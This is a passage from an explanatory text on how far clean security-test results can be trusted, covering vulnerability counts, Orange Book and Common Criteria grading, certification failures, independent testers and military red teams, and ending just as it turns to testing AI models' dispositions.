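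A company can estimate how much its earlier testers missed by running the new tool on a version of the product from before the repairs. Suppose people had found 90 vulnerabilities in that version over the years. The tool finds 75, of which 45 are among the 90 and 30 are new. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 90 × 75 / 45 = 150. By that estimate, the old methods had found 60% of the vulnerabilities, and 30 remain that neither the old methods nor the tool has found.

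This estimate may be too low if the tool is a language model, because the model may have read about the 45 known vulnerabilities in its training data and recognized them instead of finding them. That would make the overlap too large. If the tool and the earlier testers are good at finding different kinds of flaw, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

After the wave, the count will fall again as the company fixes the flaws the tool found. That decline is evidence only about the flaws this tool can find, and the next tool may start another wave. The repairs still help against attackers who use the same tool, as with fuzzing.

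Language models can also distort the record by making it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Suppose a volunteer who maintains an open-source program has time to check ten reports a week. She receives ten, and five are genuine. If people start sending another 40 false reports a week, she can check only ten of the 50, and on average she confirms one genuine flaw instead of five. The number of published flaws falls by 80%, although researchers are finding as many as before. She could discourage false reports by ending the rewards, but then some of the people who found genuine flaws may stop looking.

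### When a declining record is good evidence

A falling count of vulnerabilities is good evidence that fewer are left to find if the effort is known, the code is stable, and the search methods and disclosure rules haven't changed. Suppose the payroll company pays for 400 hours of searching every year, by similarly skilled people using the same methods. In the first year they find eight serious vulnerabilities, or one every 50 hours. Two years later they find none. If vulnerabilities were still as easy to find, and the finds were independent, the chance of finding none would be about 3 in 10,000. If the searchers had put in only 20 hours that year, the chance would be 67%, so finding none would be very weak evidence of a decline.

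Few companies can keep their code unchanged for years, but they can count vulnerabilities in old and new code separately, as Ozment and Schechter did. A declining count for the old code is then evidence about that code, while new features such as wage advances begin with no record of their own.

Using the same methods every year makes the results comparable, but the searchers may keep missing the same flaws. The company could spend most of its hours on the usual search and give the rest to newcomers who choose their own methods. If the newcomers also find little in the old code, the customer has much better reason to believe the decline is real.

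## Graded assurance in the Orange Book and Common Criteria

Buyers often have to choose a product before it has a vulnerability record, which takes years to build up. In the early 1980s the US government tried to help them by having its own experts examine and grade commercial operating systems. Each grade covered both the system's security features and the evidence that they worked.

The grading rules were the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. They came out in 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) reissued them as a standard. The evaluators worked at a new center inside the National Security Agency (NSA). The center's deputy director, Roger Schell, had helped break into Multics and had no faith in securing systems by penetrating and patching them.

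### From D to A1

Systems in division C have discretionary controls, so the owner of a file decides who may read it. Divisions B and A add mandatory controls. The system labels each file Secret, Top Secret and so on, and nobody without the right clearance can read it, even if its owner wants to share it. The Orange Book calls all the hardware and software that enforce these rules the trusted computing base, shortened here to "the core".

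| Class | What it adds | What testing has to show |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing. The system failed to qualify for a higher class. | |
| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another. | There are no obvious ways around the controls. |
| C2 | The system identifies each user, keeps an audit log and clears old data from storage before reusing it. | A search for obvious flaws in the separation of users and the protection of the log |
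| B1 | Labels, mandatory controls and a written model of the security policy | Experts study the design documents, source code and compiled code for flaws. The vendor removes or neutralizes any they find, and they test again. |
| B2 | A formal model of the policy, a carefully structured core and a search for hidden leaks | The core is "relatively resistant to penetration". |
| B3 | A core that nobody can tamper with or bypass, and that is small enough to analyze | The core is "resistant to penetration". Testers find no design flaws and only a few correctable coding flaws. |
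| A1 | No new features, but a formal specification of the design and evidence that it fits the policy model | As for B3, and the system matches the formal specification. |

The hidden leaks at B2 are called covert channels. A program that can read Top Secret data can't write it into a Secret file, but it might fill and empty the disk in a pattern that another program can detect. Evaluators could accept some of these leaks. The Orange Book calls 100 bits per second a high rate but accepts less than one bit per second in most settings. Even at one bit per second, a 56-bit encryption key could leak in about a minute, so a system with a high grade could still leak secrets.

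### Why more testing wasn't enough

The Orange Book also has guidelines for the evaluators' own testing:

| | Division C | Division B | Division A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum team | Two people with bachelor's degrees | Two with bachelor's degrees and one with a master's | One with a bachelor's degree and two with master's |
| Attacks the team must devise | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Elapsed time | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 months | 3 to 6 months |
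| Minimum hands-on testing | 20 hours | 30 hours each | 50 hours each |

These numbers are surprisingly small. Three people at 50 hours each is 150 hours for the highest grade, while the payroll company's two testers had about 160 hours between them, at ten working days each. The government's evaluators did much more preparation, since they first had to take the developer's course on the system's internals. Still, C2 and A1 systems differed mostly in how their developers had built them.

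The Department of Defense's Orange Book says that assurance in the lower classes comes mostly from testing, while systems in the higher classes get their security more from their design and structure. It explains that no test of something as complex as a computer system can be exhaustive, so there is always a chance that a later attack will succeed. A system whose main evidence is testing therefore belongs in a lower class.

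The payroll product shows why design matters. Suppose each of its 200 pages does its own permission check, and programmers forget the check on one page in 100. There is an 87% chance that at least one page lacks it. If testers examine 40 pages without error and find no flaw, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the other 160 pages lacks the check. A reference monitor would avoid this problem by putting every check in one small module.

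At B3 and A1, the number of flaws found also counted against the system. In the lower classes, a vendor could fix whatever the testers found and pass the retest, as companies can under the payment card rules. At B3, a single design flaw failed the system, and there had to be "reasonable confidence that few remain". This is a sensible response to the problem with penetrate-and-patch, because a team that finds many flaws has probably missed some too. But the Orange Book doesn't say how to measure that confidence, and no class required planted flaws.

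Some requirements dealt with tampering that no ordinary test would reveal. From B2 upward, developers needed tools to compare each new version with the previous one and check that it contained only the intended changes. A1 also required procedures to ensure that customers received exact copies of the master version. Such controls might have caught the trap door that Honeywell unknowingly shipped with Multics.

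Even A1 let developers argue informally, rather than prove, that the code fitted the formal specification. They also had to show that the specification fitted the policy model, using formal methods where tools existed. An early draft of the Orange Book had a higher class, A2, with formal verification down to the source code, but the final version only discusses this as a future possibility.

### How the high grades died out

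Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* reports that the people who wrote the criteria expected vendors to start at C2, move quickly to B1, and then build the really secure systems at B2 and above. By 1990, only Multics and SCOMP, a secure Honeywell minicomputer, had completed evaluation as general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above. Lipner's table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeated evaluations of the same products. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and 15 were at B2 or above.

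Lipner's main explanation is low demand for the high grades. In 1990, Digital Equipment canceled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a security consulting company. Commercial customers didn't need mandatory controls, and the government market was too small to change how vendors built their products.

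The controls also made systems hard to use. In an experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory, a message system that followed the standard policy model was almost unusable. Developers could make such systems usable by exempting some trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the argument that the model guaranteed security.

Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the rules meant. An early draft of the Orange Book named real systems as examples of each class, but the final version left them out. The draft's example of C2 was IBM's RACF, an access control product for mainframes, yet in 1984 the evaluators put it in C1. Discussion at the time centered on its failure to keep deleted data out of new files. Evaluators later demanded design documents even for C2 and B1 systems, and vendors paid people to write documents that their developers didn't use.

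In the late 1980s the government changed its aim and promoted "C2 by '92". This led most major vendors to have their operating systems evaluated at C2. But vendors who also wanted to sell in Europe needed a second evaluation there, so pressure grew for a single international scheme.

Lipner reviewed drafts of the Orange Book and worked for Digital Equipment, so his account of the disputes may favor the vendors. But his figures come from the government's list of evaluated products, and they show that hardly anyone sold the high-grade systems the Orange Book was most meant to encourage. The Orange Book therefore never provided a good test of whether high grades prevent attacks.

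### What Common Criteria evaluates

Common Criteria, the international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart around 1999. When Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine others accepted the results. The current edition (Common Criteria, 2022) is the first major revision since 2017.

An Orange Book class came with a fixed set of features. In Common Criteria, a vendor can choose which security claims to have evaluated. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), written by a company that evaluates products, explains the main terms, which fit the payroll product as follows:

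- **Target of evaluation:** the exact thing that evaluators examine, such as the login and payslip module of release 5.1.
- **Security target:** the document that lists the security requirements for that particular product, such as "an employee can open only her own payslips".
- **Protection profile:** a set of requirements for a type of product, such as all payroll systems. A group of customers could write one and ask every vendor to meet it.

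A Common Criteria evaluation checks a product against its security target. If the security target leaves out the product's phone app, so does the evaluation, just as a penetration test leaves out anything outside its scope.

The security target also states how much evidence the evaluators need. ISO/IEC (2022), which publishes Common Criteria as an international standard, describes the evaluation assurance levels, or EALs, as ready-made packages of assurance requirements. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) confirms that levels 1 to 7 carried over into the current edition. At EAL1 evaluators mostly test whether the product's functions work, while EAL7 requires a formal, mathematical design. A higher level means more evidence for the claims in the security target, but those claims may be very modest, so a product evaluated at EAL2 can have more security features than one evaluated at EAL6.

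### Scoring an attack

A Common Criteria evaluation includes a vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators look for ways to attack the product. The analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the higher ones assume a more capable attacker. Evaluators add up points for how hard a vulnerability is to exploit, and use the total to decide whether it matters at a given level.

The points cover five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, gives these values from the general Common Criteria methodology for the first four:

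| Factor | Easy attack | Hardest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a week: 1 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Critical secrets: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |

Suppose an employee with no special skills notices the number in her payslip's web address and takes three days to work out how to open other people's payslips. The attack scores 1 point for time, none for expertise or knowledge, and none for access because she can log in whenever she likes. Her only equipment is a web browser, which adds no points, so the attack stays at the bottom of the scale. The hardest attack in the table scores 48 points before evaluators add any for equipment.

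An attack's score can fall after an evaluation. Suppose the company scrambles the payslip numbers with a method that only a few of its developers know. An otherwise identical attack now scores 12 because it requires critical knowledge. If a former developer posts the method online, the score falls back to 1, although the product hasn't changed.

Evaluators convert the total into a category of attack potential: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, the Swedish government agency that runs the country's certification scheme, uses the example of AVA_VAN.2, which assures resistance to attackers with Basic potential. At this level, evaluators report any remaining vulnerability that needs Enhanced-Basic potential, but don't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. FMV explains that evaluators typically wouldn't recognize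 vulnerabilities that require a very capable attacker.

A product can therefore pass at AVA_VAN.2 even if its evaluators know how a slightly better attacker could break in. A buyer who expects stronger attackers needs a higher level, and may find the report on remaining vulnerabilities more useful than the certificate.

Scoring is harder when one person finds an attack and many others repeat it. Smart-card evaluators handle this by giving separate points for finding an attack and for carrying it out. On GlobalPlatform's figures, an attack that takes several experts with secret knowledge more than four months to find scores 22 points for time, expertise and knowledge. If anyone can then repeat it in less than a day using public information, that adds only 3 points, for a total of 25. If repeating it is as hard as it can be, that adds 21, for a total of 43.

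GlobalPlatform warns that attacks that spread easily are catastrophic for connected devices. It also lists problems with applying the smart-card approach to these devices. One is that evaluators don't really consider attacks made up of several parts. This gap is serious because an attacker may combine minor flaws that would each pass the evaluation.

### What a certificate claims

Suppose the payroll company has its module evaluated at EAL2, which includes AVA_VAN.2. Written out in full, the certificate's claim would be something like this:

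> Evaluators examined the login and payslip module of release 5.1, set up as its manual describes. They did the work that EAL2 requires and found that the module meets the requirements in its security target. They found no vulnerability that an attacker with Basic attack potential could exploit, assuming that administrators are trustworthy and the database server is secure.

This doesn't cover release 5.2, other modules or a customer who ignores the manual. It also doesn't cover an administrator who steals bank details, because the security target was written on the assumption that administrators would not do this.

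Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that the Ware report had asked for more than this in 1970. It distinguished between three certifications:

- **Design certification** establishes that the safeguards in the product work and together provide acceptable protection.
- **Installation certification** establishes that those safeguards are present and working at a particular site, and that the site's procedures and physical security are adequate.
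- **Recertification** repeats some of this work periodically, as circumstances require.

The Orange Book and Common Criteria provide only design certification. For the payroll product, installation certification would include checking how the customer connected the module to her company's login service and who has administrator accounts. Recertification would address release 5.2 and the developer's posting of the secret method online. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* adds that the report also called for its penetration tests to be repeated periodically.

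The Department of Defense stated from the start that a product evaluation "does not constitute certification or accreditation" for use in any particular setting. But Murdoch and colleagues found that organizations often treat installation as an afterthought and check it much less rigorously. Certificates for payment card terminals do expire, but usually after the manufacturer has stopped selling the product. Murdoch and colleagues suggest recertifying products whenever criminals learn a new technique.

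### Two failures in the payments industry

The IBM 4758 was a device that banks used to store encryption keys. It was certified at level 4, the highest level of FIPS-140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. A thief trying to get the keys out by force would have had to defeat layers of protective mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation covered only the hardware and core software, not the program that controlled who could do what with the keys.

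The missing flaw was in that program. The device protected important keys with 112-bit keys, each made of two 56-bit halves. Guessing a 112-bit key takes up to 5 × 10³³ attempts, which is hopeless. For compatibility with older systems, though, the device also created single 56-bit keys, and it didn't check that the two halves of a long key belonged together. The attack worked like this:

1. Have the device create two 56-bit keys.
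2. Find both by trying every possibility. This takes at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, and in 2001 it took two days.
3. Have the device join them into one 112-bit key, which the attacker now knows.
4. Have the device export the bank's other keys, encrypted with that key, and decrypt them.

The certificate could be entirely accurate about the hardware and still be of little help to a bank, because it did not cover the rules the bank cared about.

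The other device was the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their PINs. The British payments industry required such terminals to resist attempts to add a device that records PINs. Murdoch and colleagues found that an attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paper clip onto a wire that carried unencrypted card details and PINs. The terminal had a compartment at the back where the recording device would fit. Criminals had carried out similar attacks on it.

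Vendors advertised the i3300 as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had certified the result. APACS, the industry group that ran this arrangement, called such terminals "evaluated" instead of "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers would notice. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the terminal, and were refused a copy of the report.

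The i3300 is the stronger evidence against laboratories, because its flaw was in the feature they were supposed to check. The evaluators of the IBM 4758 never examined the faulty program, so that failure doesn't show how good they were at finding flaws.

### Letting the vendor choose the laboratory

NSA's own evaluators graded products under the Orange Book. Under FIPS-140 and Common Criteria, the vendor chooses a commercial laboratory, which gives the vendor a reason to look for a less thorough one. Suppose a product has three serious flaws. If one laboratory independently finds each flaw 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, the product has a 0.8% chance of a clean result from the first and a 22% chance from the second. A vendor who knows this and cares only about the certificate will choose the second.

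Government bodies try to prevent this by licensing the laboratories and issuing the certificates themselves. But they rely mainly on the laboratory's report, and in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its license. Laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for using commercial laboratories, but question whether manufacturers should choose the laboratory when other people have to rely on the result.

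### Do higher grades mean fewer vulnerabilities?

Lipner writes that in the late 1990s, people who looked for vulnerabilities in commercial products showed that evaluated ones "fared no better under attack than any others". If true, this is a serious criticism of an expensive process, but he gives no figures. Most products evaluated under the Orange Book also had low grades, which gave little assurance of resistance to a skilled attacker. People search popular products for vulnerabilities more than others, so a fair comparison would be between products of similar type, size and popularity but different grades.

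According to Lipner, the countries in Common Criteria nevertheless concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit. In 2014 the US scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to precise tests of specific features. An ISO/IEC technical report (2022) describes two approaches in the current edition of Common Criteria, attack-based and specification-based evaluation. These are close to test-to-fail and test-to-pass, respectively.

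Precise tests give laboratories less room to be lenient, and they are cheaper and easier to repeat. But a product can pass them all and still have serious flaws, which brings back the problem the Orange Book was meant to solve.

### The case for grades

Defenders of graded assurance can reply that a grade is a more honest claim than most about security. It records what the evaluators examined, how much work they did and how strong an attacker they had in mind, without claiming that the product is secure. That record remains true when someone finds a new flaw. A buyer can use it to compare products and decide how much assurance she is willing to pay for. The payroll company's summary letter gives her none of this information.

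This is a good argument, and the higher grades also provide evidence about design that no penetration test can supply. But a grade mostly measures effort, and the customer still doesn't know what proportion of flaws the evaluators detect. Schemes could estimate this by sending laboratories products with planted flaws, and publish the results alongside the certificates.

The claim is also honest only if the people relying on it can see its limits. Murdoch and colleagues describe disputes in which banks accused customers of carelessness or fraud and asked courts to accept the certification of their systems as evidence, often without disclosing the certification reports. Without the report, a customer can't find out whether the evaluation covered the part of the system that failed.

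## Independent testers and defense red teams

Common Criteria lets a vendor choose its own laboratory, so the vendor can pick one that won't test thoroughly. The usual remedy is to give the work to testers whom the developer can't pressure. But a team that is independent in one sense may not be in another.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012 is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for verification and validation. Verification checks whether the products of each development stage meet that stage's requirements, and validation checks whether the product suits its purpose and users. When people outside the development team do this work, engineers call it independent verification and validation, or IV&V.

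A National Academies chapter on IV&V calls independence its "most misunderstood" feature and defines it as the team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. Engineers divide it into three parts:

- **Technical independence:** the testers did not help build the product, and they form their own view of what could go wrong.
- **Managerial independence:** they belong to a separate organization, choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without needing the developer's approval.
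- **Financial independence:** someone outside the development team controls their budget, so the developer can't end the testing by cutting it.

The payroll company's two testers had technical independence, since they had not built the product. But their client chose the scope, ruled out some attacks and paid the bill, so they had little managerial or financial independence.

Financial independence matters most when a project is in trouble. The National Academies chapter recommends more IV&V when software changes are large, deadlines are critical and an undiscovered error would be costly. It warns that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut IV&V instead.

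IEEE 1012 gives the definition as guidance, in an annex marked "informative" (IEEE, 2012), so a customer who hears that a vendor follows the standard should still ask which kinds of independence the testers had. JDN's *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, from a Malaysian government handbook, is stricter and requires all three kinds at every stage from requirements to maintenance.

NASA's independent verification and validation (IV&V) program has a separate facility in West Virginia and reports to the agency's safety office, not to the projects it checks. In NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the work begins with planning, then covers the system's concept documents, and then its requirements. The analysts can therefore find some flaws before anyone writes code. In the payroll product, they could ask why every "manager" may read every payslip while the problem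 can still be fixed by changing one sentence in the requirements.

JDN lists finding problems earlier as one aim of independent verification and validation (IV&V). IV&V plausibly does this, but stating the aim isn't evidence that it does, and some of the benefit would come from starting early, which developers can do themselves. Measuring what independence adds would require giving the same documents to an outside team and an equally skilled inside team at the same time, then comparing what they found.

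### Separate teams can make the same mistakes

All three kinds of independence are organizational rather than statistical. Two teams are statistically independent if learning that one missed a flaw makes it no more likely that the other missed it too. Two companies with different owners and no contact can easily fail to meet this definition.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with programmers. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, found that 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The result is striking because people at two universities wrote the versions independently from one specification, and each version was extremely reliable on its own (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990, *Analysis of faults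 in an N-version software experiment*).

Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that separately written program versions fail independently, at the 99% confidence level, but limited the conclusion to the one problem their programmers had solved. Some supporters of majority voting between versions attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed what they did.

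The experiment was about writing programs, not testing them. But one explanation for the joint failures, that some problems are hard for nearly everyone, applies to testers as well, and shared training probably makes it worse. Suppose half of a product's serious flaws are missing permission checks and half are timing errors. The first test team finds 95% of the permission flaws but only 25% of the timing errors, so it finds 60% overall and misses 40%. The company can hire any of three second teams, each of which also finds 60% overall:

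| Second team | Permission flaws found | Timing errors found | Flaws that both teams miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training as the first | 95% | 25% | 28% |
| Equally good at both kinds | 60% | 60% | 16% |
| Opposite strengths | 25% | 95% | 4% |

These figures assume that, for any one kind of flaw, the two teams' misses are independent. Even so, the team with the same training is much less useful than the others, because both teams are weak at finding the same kind of flaw. If the customer began with a 50% probability of a serious flaw, two clean results would lower it to 22% with the first choice and 4% with the last. A team with different strengths can be more useful than a statistically independent one.

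The question has come up again because AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions written from one specification. Versions from a single language model are a doubtful substitute for versions from separate teams, since the same misreading of the specification may appear in all of them.

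### Who may attack a military network

Under a DoD (2024) instruction, the National Security Agency certifies each of the US military's cyber red teams, evaluating whether the team can imitate an enemy with minimal risk to the networks. US Cyber Command then accredits the team, which permits it to operate across the department's networks. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, after its leaders approved a red team in 2021, the team had to collect documents and complete the NSA's required training before the NSA would assess it.

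A certified team must normally be able to do three jobs. As a tester, it attacks systems that the military is still buying, and sometimes does so openly and with the owners' help. As an assessor, it attacks live networks. As an aggressor, it plays a particular enemy in a training exercise.

When a red team attacks a live network, only a few "trusted agents" in the target organization know what it is doing. They sign non-disclosure agreements and may not reveal when an operation starts or which internet addresses the team uses. Afterward, the organization has to destroy any reference material it made during the operation that lists the team's addresses and technical signatures. Otherwise the defenders could recognize the next red team by its address, and detecting it would not show that they could spot a real intruder.

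The DoD also sets minimum training standards, brings the teams together to share techniques and has Cyber Command issue guidance on distributing tools among them. This is a sensible way to improve the weakest teams, but it also makes the teams more alike, so a second certified team may be closer to the top row of the table than the bottom row.

### Cooperative and adversarial tests

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OTE Guidance* (2018) calls for two assessments of a system's cybersecurity, and OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025), issued in October by the Navy's operational testers, still covers both.

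The first is the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) described it as an open examination intended to identify all significant vulnerabilities. Testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff, scan the system and try passwords. What they learn can also substitute for the months of reconnaissance an enemy would do.

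In the adversarial assessment, a team then attacks the system as an enemy would. Such operational tests include the system's usual operators, network defenders and help desk, because an attack's effect on a mission depends on whether people notice it and recover from it.

Clean results from a cooperative assessment and a red team exercise are not interchangeable. The cooperative assessment is better evidence about individual flaws because its testers are trying to list them. A red team with a goal can stop at the first way in that works. If it fails, the cause may be alert defenders, and a flaw may remain that an attacker could exploit when fewer of them are watching, such as on a holiday.

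### What testers did to weapon systems

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the results of such tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Its auditors read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapon systems and interviewed officials from nine programs. They concluded that nearly all major systems that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could compromise a mission.

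The testers often got in easily. A team of two gained access to one system in an hour and full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems ran commercial or open-source software with the default passwords still in place, so the testers looked them up on the internet. One system limited what each user could do but didn't encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password.

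Once inside, one team watched the operators' screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

The defenders often failed to notice the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers imitated an attack by rebooting a system, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

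The testers did all this with simple to moderately advanced tools and under tight limits. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. The tests generally left out special components such as industrial control systems, which can run a ship's engines. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. One weapon system used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Another team worked in a laboratory and had to simulate the system's outside communications.

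Such limits weaken the evidence from a clean result but not from a break-in. If two people with basic tools can take control in a day, a well-funded enemy with months to work can presumably do it too. A failure by the same two people would have revealed little about what that enemy could do. GAO's one fairly clean result applies only to remote attackers. The system did not protect against people authorized to use it or people who could physically reach it, such as a visitor touring a ship.

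GAO's examples don't show how common each problem was, and the programs could still repair the flaws before the weapons reached the troops. One test official told the auditors that break-in time is a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker won't care whether getting a password takes hours or days. That is a good reason not to read too much into the nine seconds, or into the hours Karger and Schell gave for each attack on Multics.

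### How program officials responded

Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They cited the security controls they had installed, but testers routinely defeated controls that the programs had implemented badly.

Other officials questioned the tests because the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Test organizations and the NSA replied that the extra information makes up for the testers' limited time and money, which is the usual answer to calls for black-box tests. The officials' objection is reasonable when estimating how likely an attack is to succeed this year, but how the testers learned about a flaw doesn't affect whether it exists.

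GAO also found that officials already knew about some of the flaws. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the new test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. The officials said that they had identified a solution and that a contractor error had kept it from being put in place. In this case, the independent testers mainly showed that known flaws were still there.

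According to test officials, before about 2014 program offices had tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments by arguing that their systems had no cybersecurity requirements and so should not be evaluated on cybersecurity. This is an extreme form of test-to-pass reasoning, since it would let a program avoid a test by leaving out a requirement.

### A verdict on the test as well as the weapon

DOT&E reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. It judges whether each test was adequate separately from how the weapon performed, which is its most useful practice for readers of clean results. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates the testing in 26 evaluations as adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The reasons for the lower ratings included too little data, poor simulations and tests on systems that differed from those the troops would receive. The office also noted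 limitations such as networks that cyber testers were not allowed to touch.

The office withholds a verdict when it lacks the data. In 10 of its 28 system reports, it could not judge at least one of three qualities. A weapon is effective if it can carry out its missions, suitable if it is reliable and usable enough, and survivable if it can withstand attack, including by computer. For the systems that the office could judge, the results were:

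| | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The rise in survivability is encouraging but could easily be chance. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would get good results about 12% of the time. The systems also change from year to year. Most of the six that fell short did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

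Edwards (2019) reports in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* that red teams were finding it harder to breach military networks by fiscal 2018. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, estimated that the improvements were not outpacing the growing abilities of potential enemies. A red team's failure to get in is evidence only about enemies no better than that team.

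The office now has fewer people for this work. On May 27, 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered it to reduce its workforce and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

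The staff feared that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also worried that the military services might avoid some tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes this route as bypassing the traditional process. Staff who have lost colleagues have an interest in saying the cuts do harm, but GAO agreed that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. As with a falling count of vulnerabilities, if the office reports fewer shortfalls over the next few years, readers won't be able to tell whether weapons improved or fewer people were checking.

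### Millennium Challenge 2002

An exercise's rules can decide its result even when the red team is skilled and willing to win. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a huge war game that combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that the American side could not intercept them, then sank much of its simulated fleet in a surprise attack.

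The organizers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They later restricted what Van Riper's forces could do, and he gave up his command in protest, saying it had become scripted. The American side won.

The organizers replied that the exercise was meant to try out new ideas and procedures as well as to see who would win. They had many live units for a limited time, and stopping after the first attack would have wasted most of that time. This is a good reason to restore the ships, but not to treat the later victory as evidence that the new ideas would work against an enemy free to act as it chose. The surprise attack was better evidence on that question, though a simulation can also be unrealistic in the attacker's favor.

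The same conflict remains in the DoD's current rules for cyber red teams. When they act as aggressors in an exercise, they have to work at a pace "geared to the training audience and objectives". An instructor who wants defenders to practice recovering from an attack may need to hold the red team back so there is something left to recover. The defenders can learn a lot from such an exercise, but surviving it doesn't show that they would survive an enemy who is not held back.

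### Attacks on live banks

European financial authorities use a similar test on banks, called threat-led penetration testing. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks developed, specialists first study which attackers are likely to target a particular bank and what methods those attackers use. A red team then uses the same methods on the bank's live systems, while only a small group inside the bank knows about the test. Afterward, the red team and the bank's defenders review the attack together.

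The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for financial firms that the authorities select. After the test, an authority attests that it met the requirements, so that authorities in other countries can accept it without asking for another. The attestation does not certify that the firm kept the attackers out, so a bank whose payment system was reached by the red team can receive the same attestation as a bank that stopped the attack at the first step.

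The bank can get its attestation whatever the testers find, as long as it follows the rules and plans its repairs. This makes the attestation less impressive to a customer, but it also gives the bank less reason to want weak testers than a company that needs a clean report has.

### Outsiders with inside knowledge

Developers know things about a system that no outsider will learn in two weeks, such as which code they wrote in a hurry, which checks they meant to add later and which parts nobody understands anymore. They would often be the best testers if they looked for flaws as hard as an outsider would and reported everything they found.

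A clean report can mean either that nobody found a flaw or that nobody reported one. Suppose the payroll company's own developers would find a particular flaw 80% of the time, but would report it in only half of those cases because a release is due. The customer then hears about it 40% of the time. Outsiders who have only the web address always report the flaw when they find it, but they find it only 30% of the time, so the customer hears about it less often. If those outsiders also get the source code, the design documents and a day with the developers, they may find it 65% of the time. Independent testers are therefore more useful when they have this kind of access, as they do in a cooperative assessment. Outside evaluators of AI models also depend on the developer for access.

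Access also has a drawback, because outsiders can pick up the developers' assumptions along with their knowledge. If a developer says that nobody could guess a payslip's number, a tester may take her word for it and move on to another page. To guard against this, testers can write down what they suspect before they meet the developers, and drop an item only after they have tested it themselves.

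## Clean results in tests of AI models' dispositions

A payslip page that lacks a permission check will show another employee's payslip every time someone requests it. AI models are less consistent because they generate their output partly at random, so a model that refuses a request nine times may comply the tenth. Developers who test a model's dispositions therefore estimate how often it misbehaves, and their test runs are usually a tiny fraction of the requests the model will receive after release.

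### How developers test dispositions

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the flagship model it released in September, contains examples of most of the methods in use:

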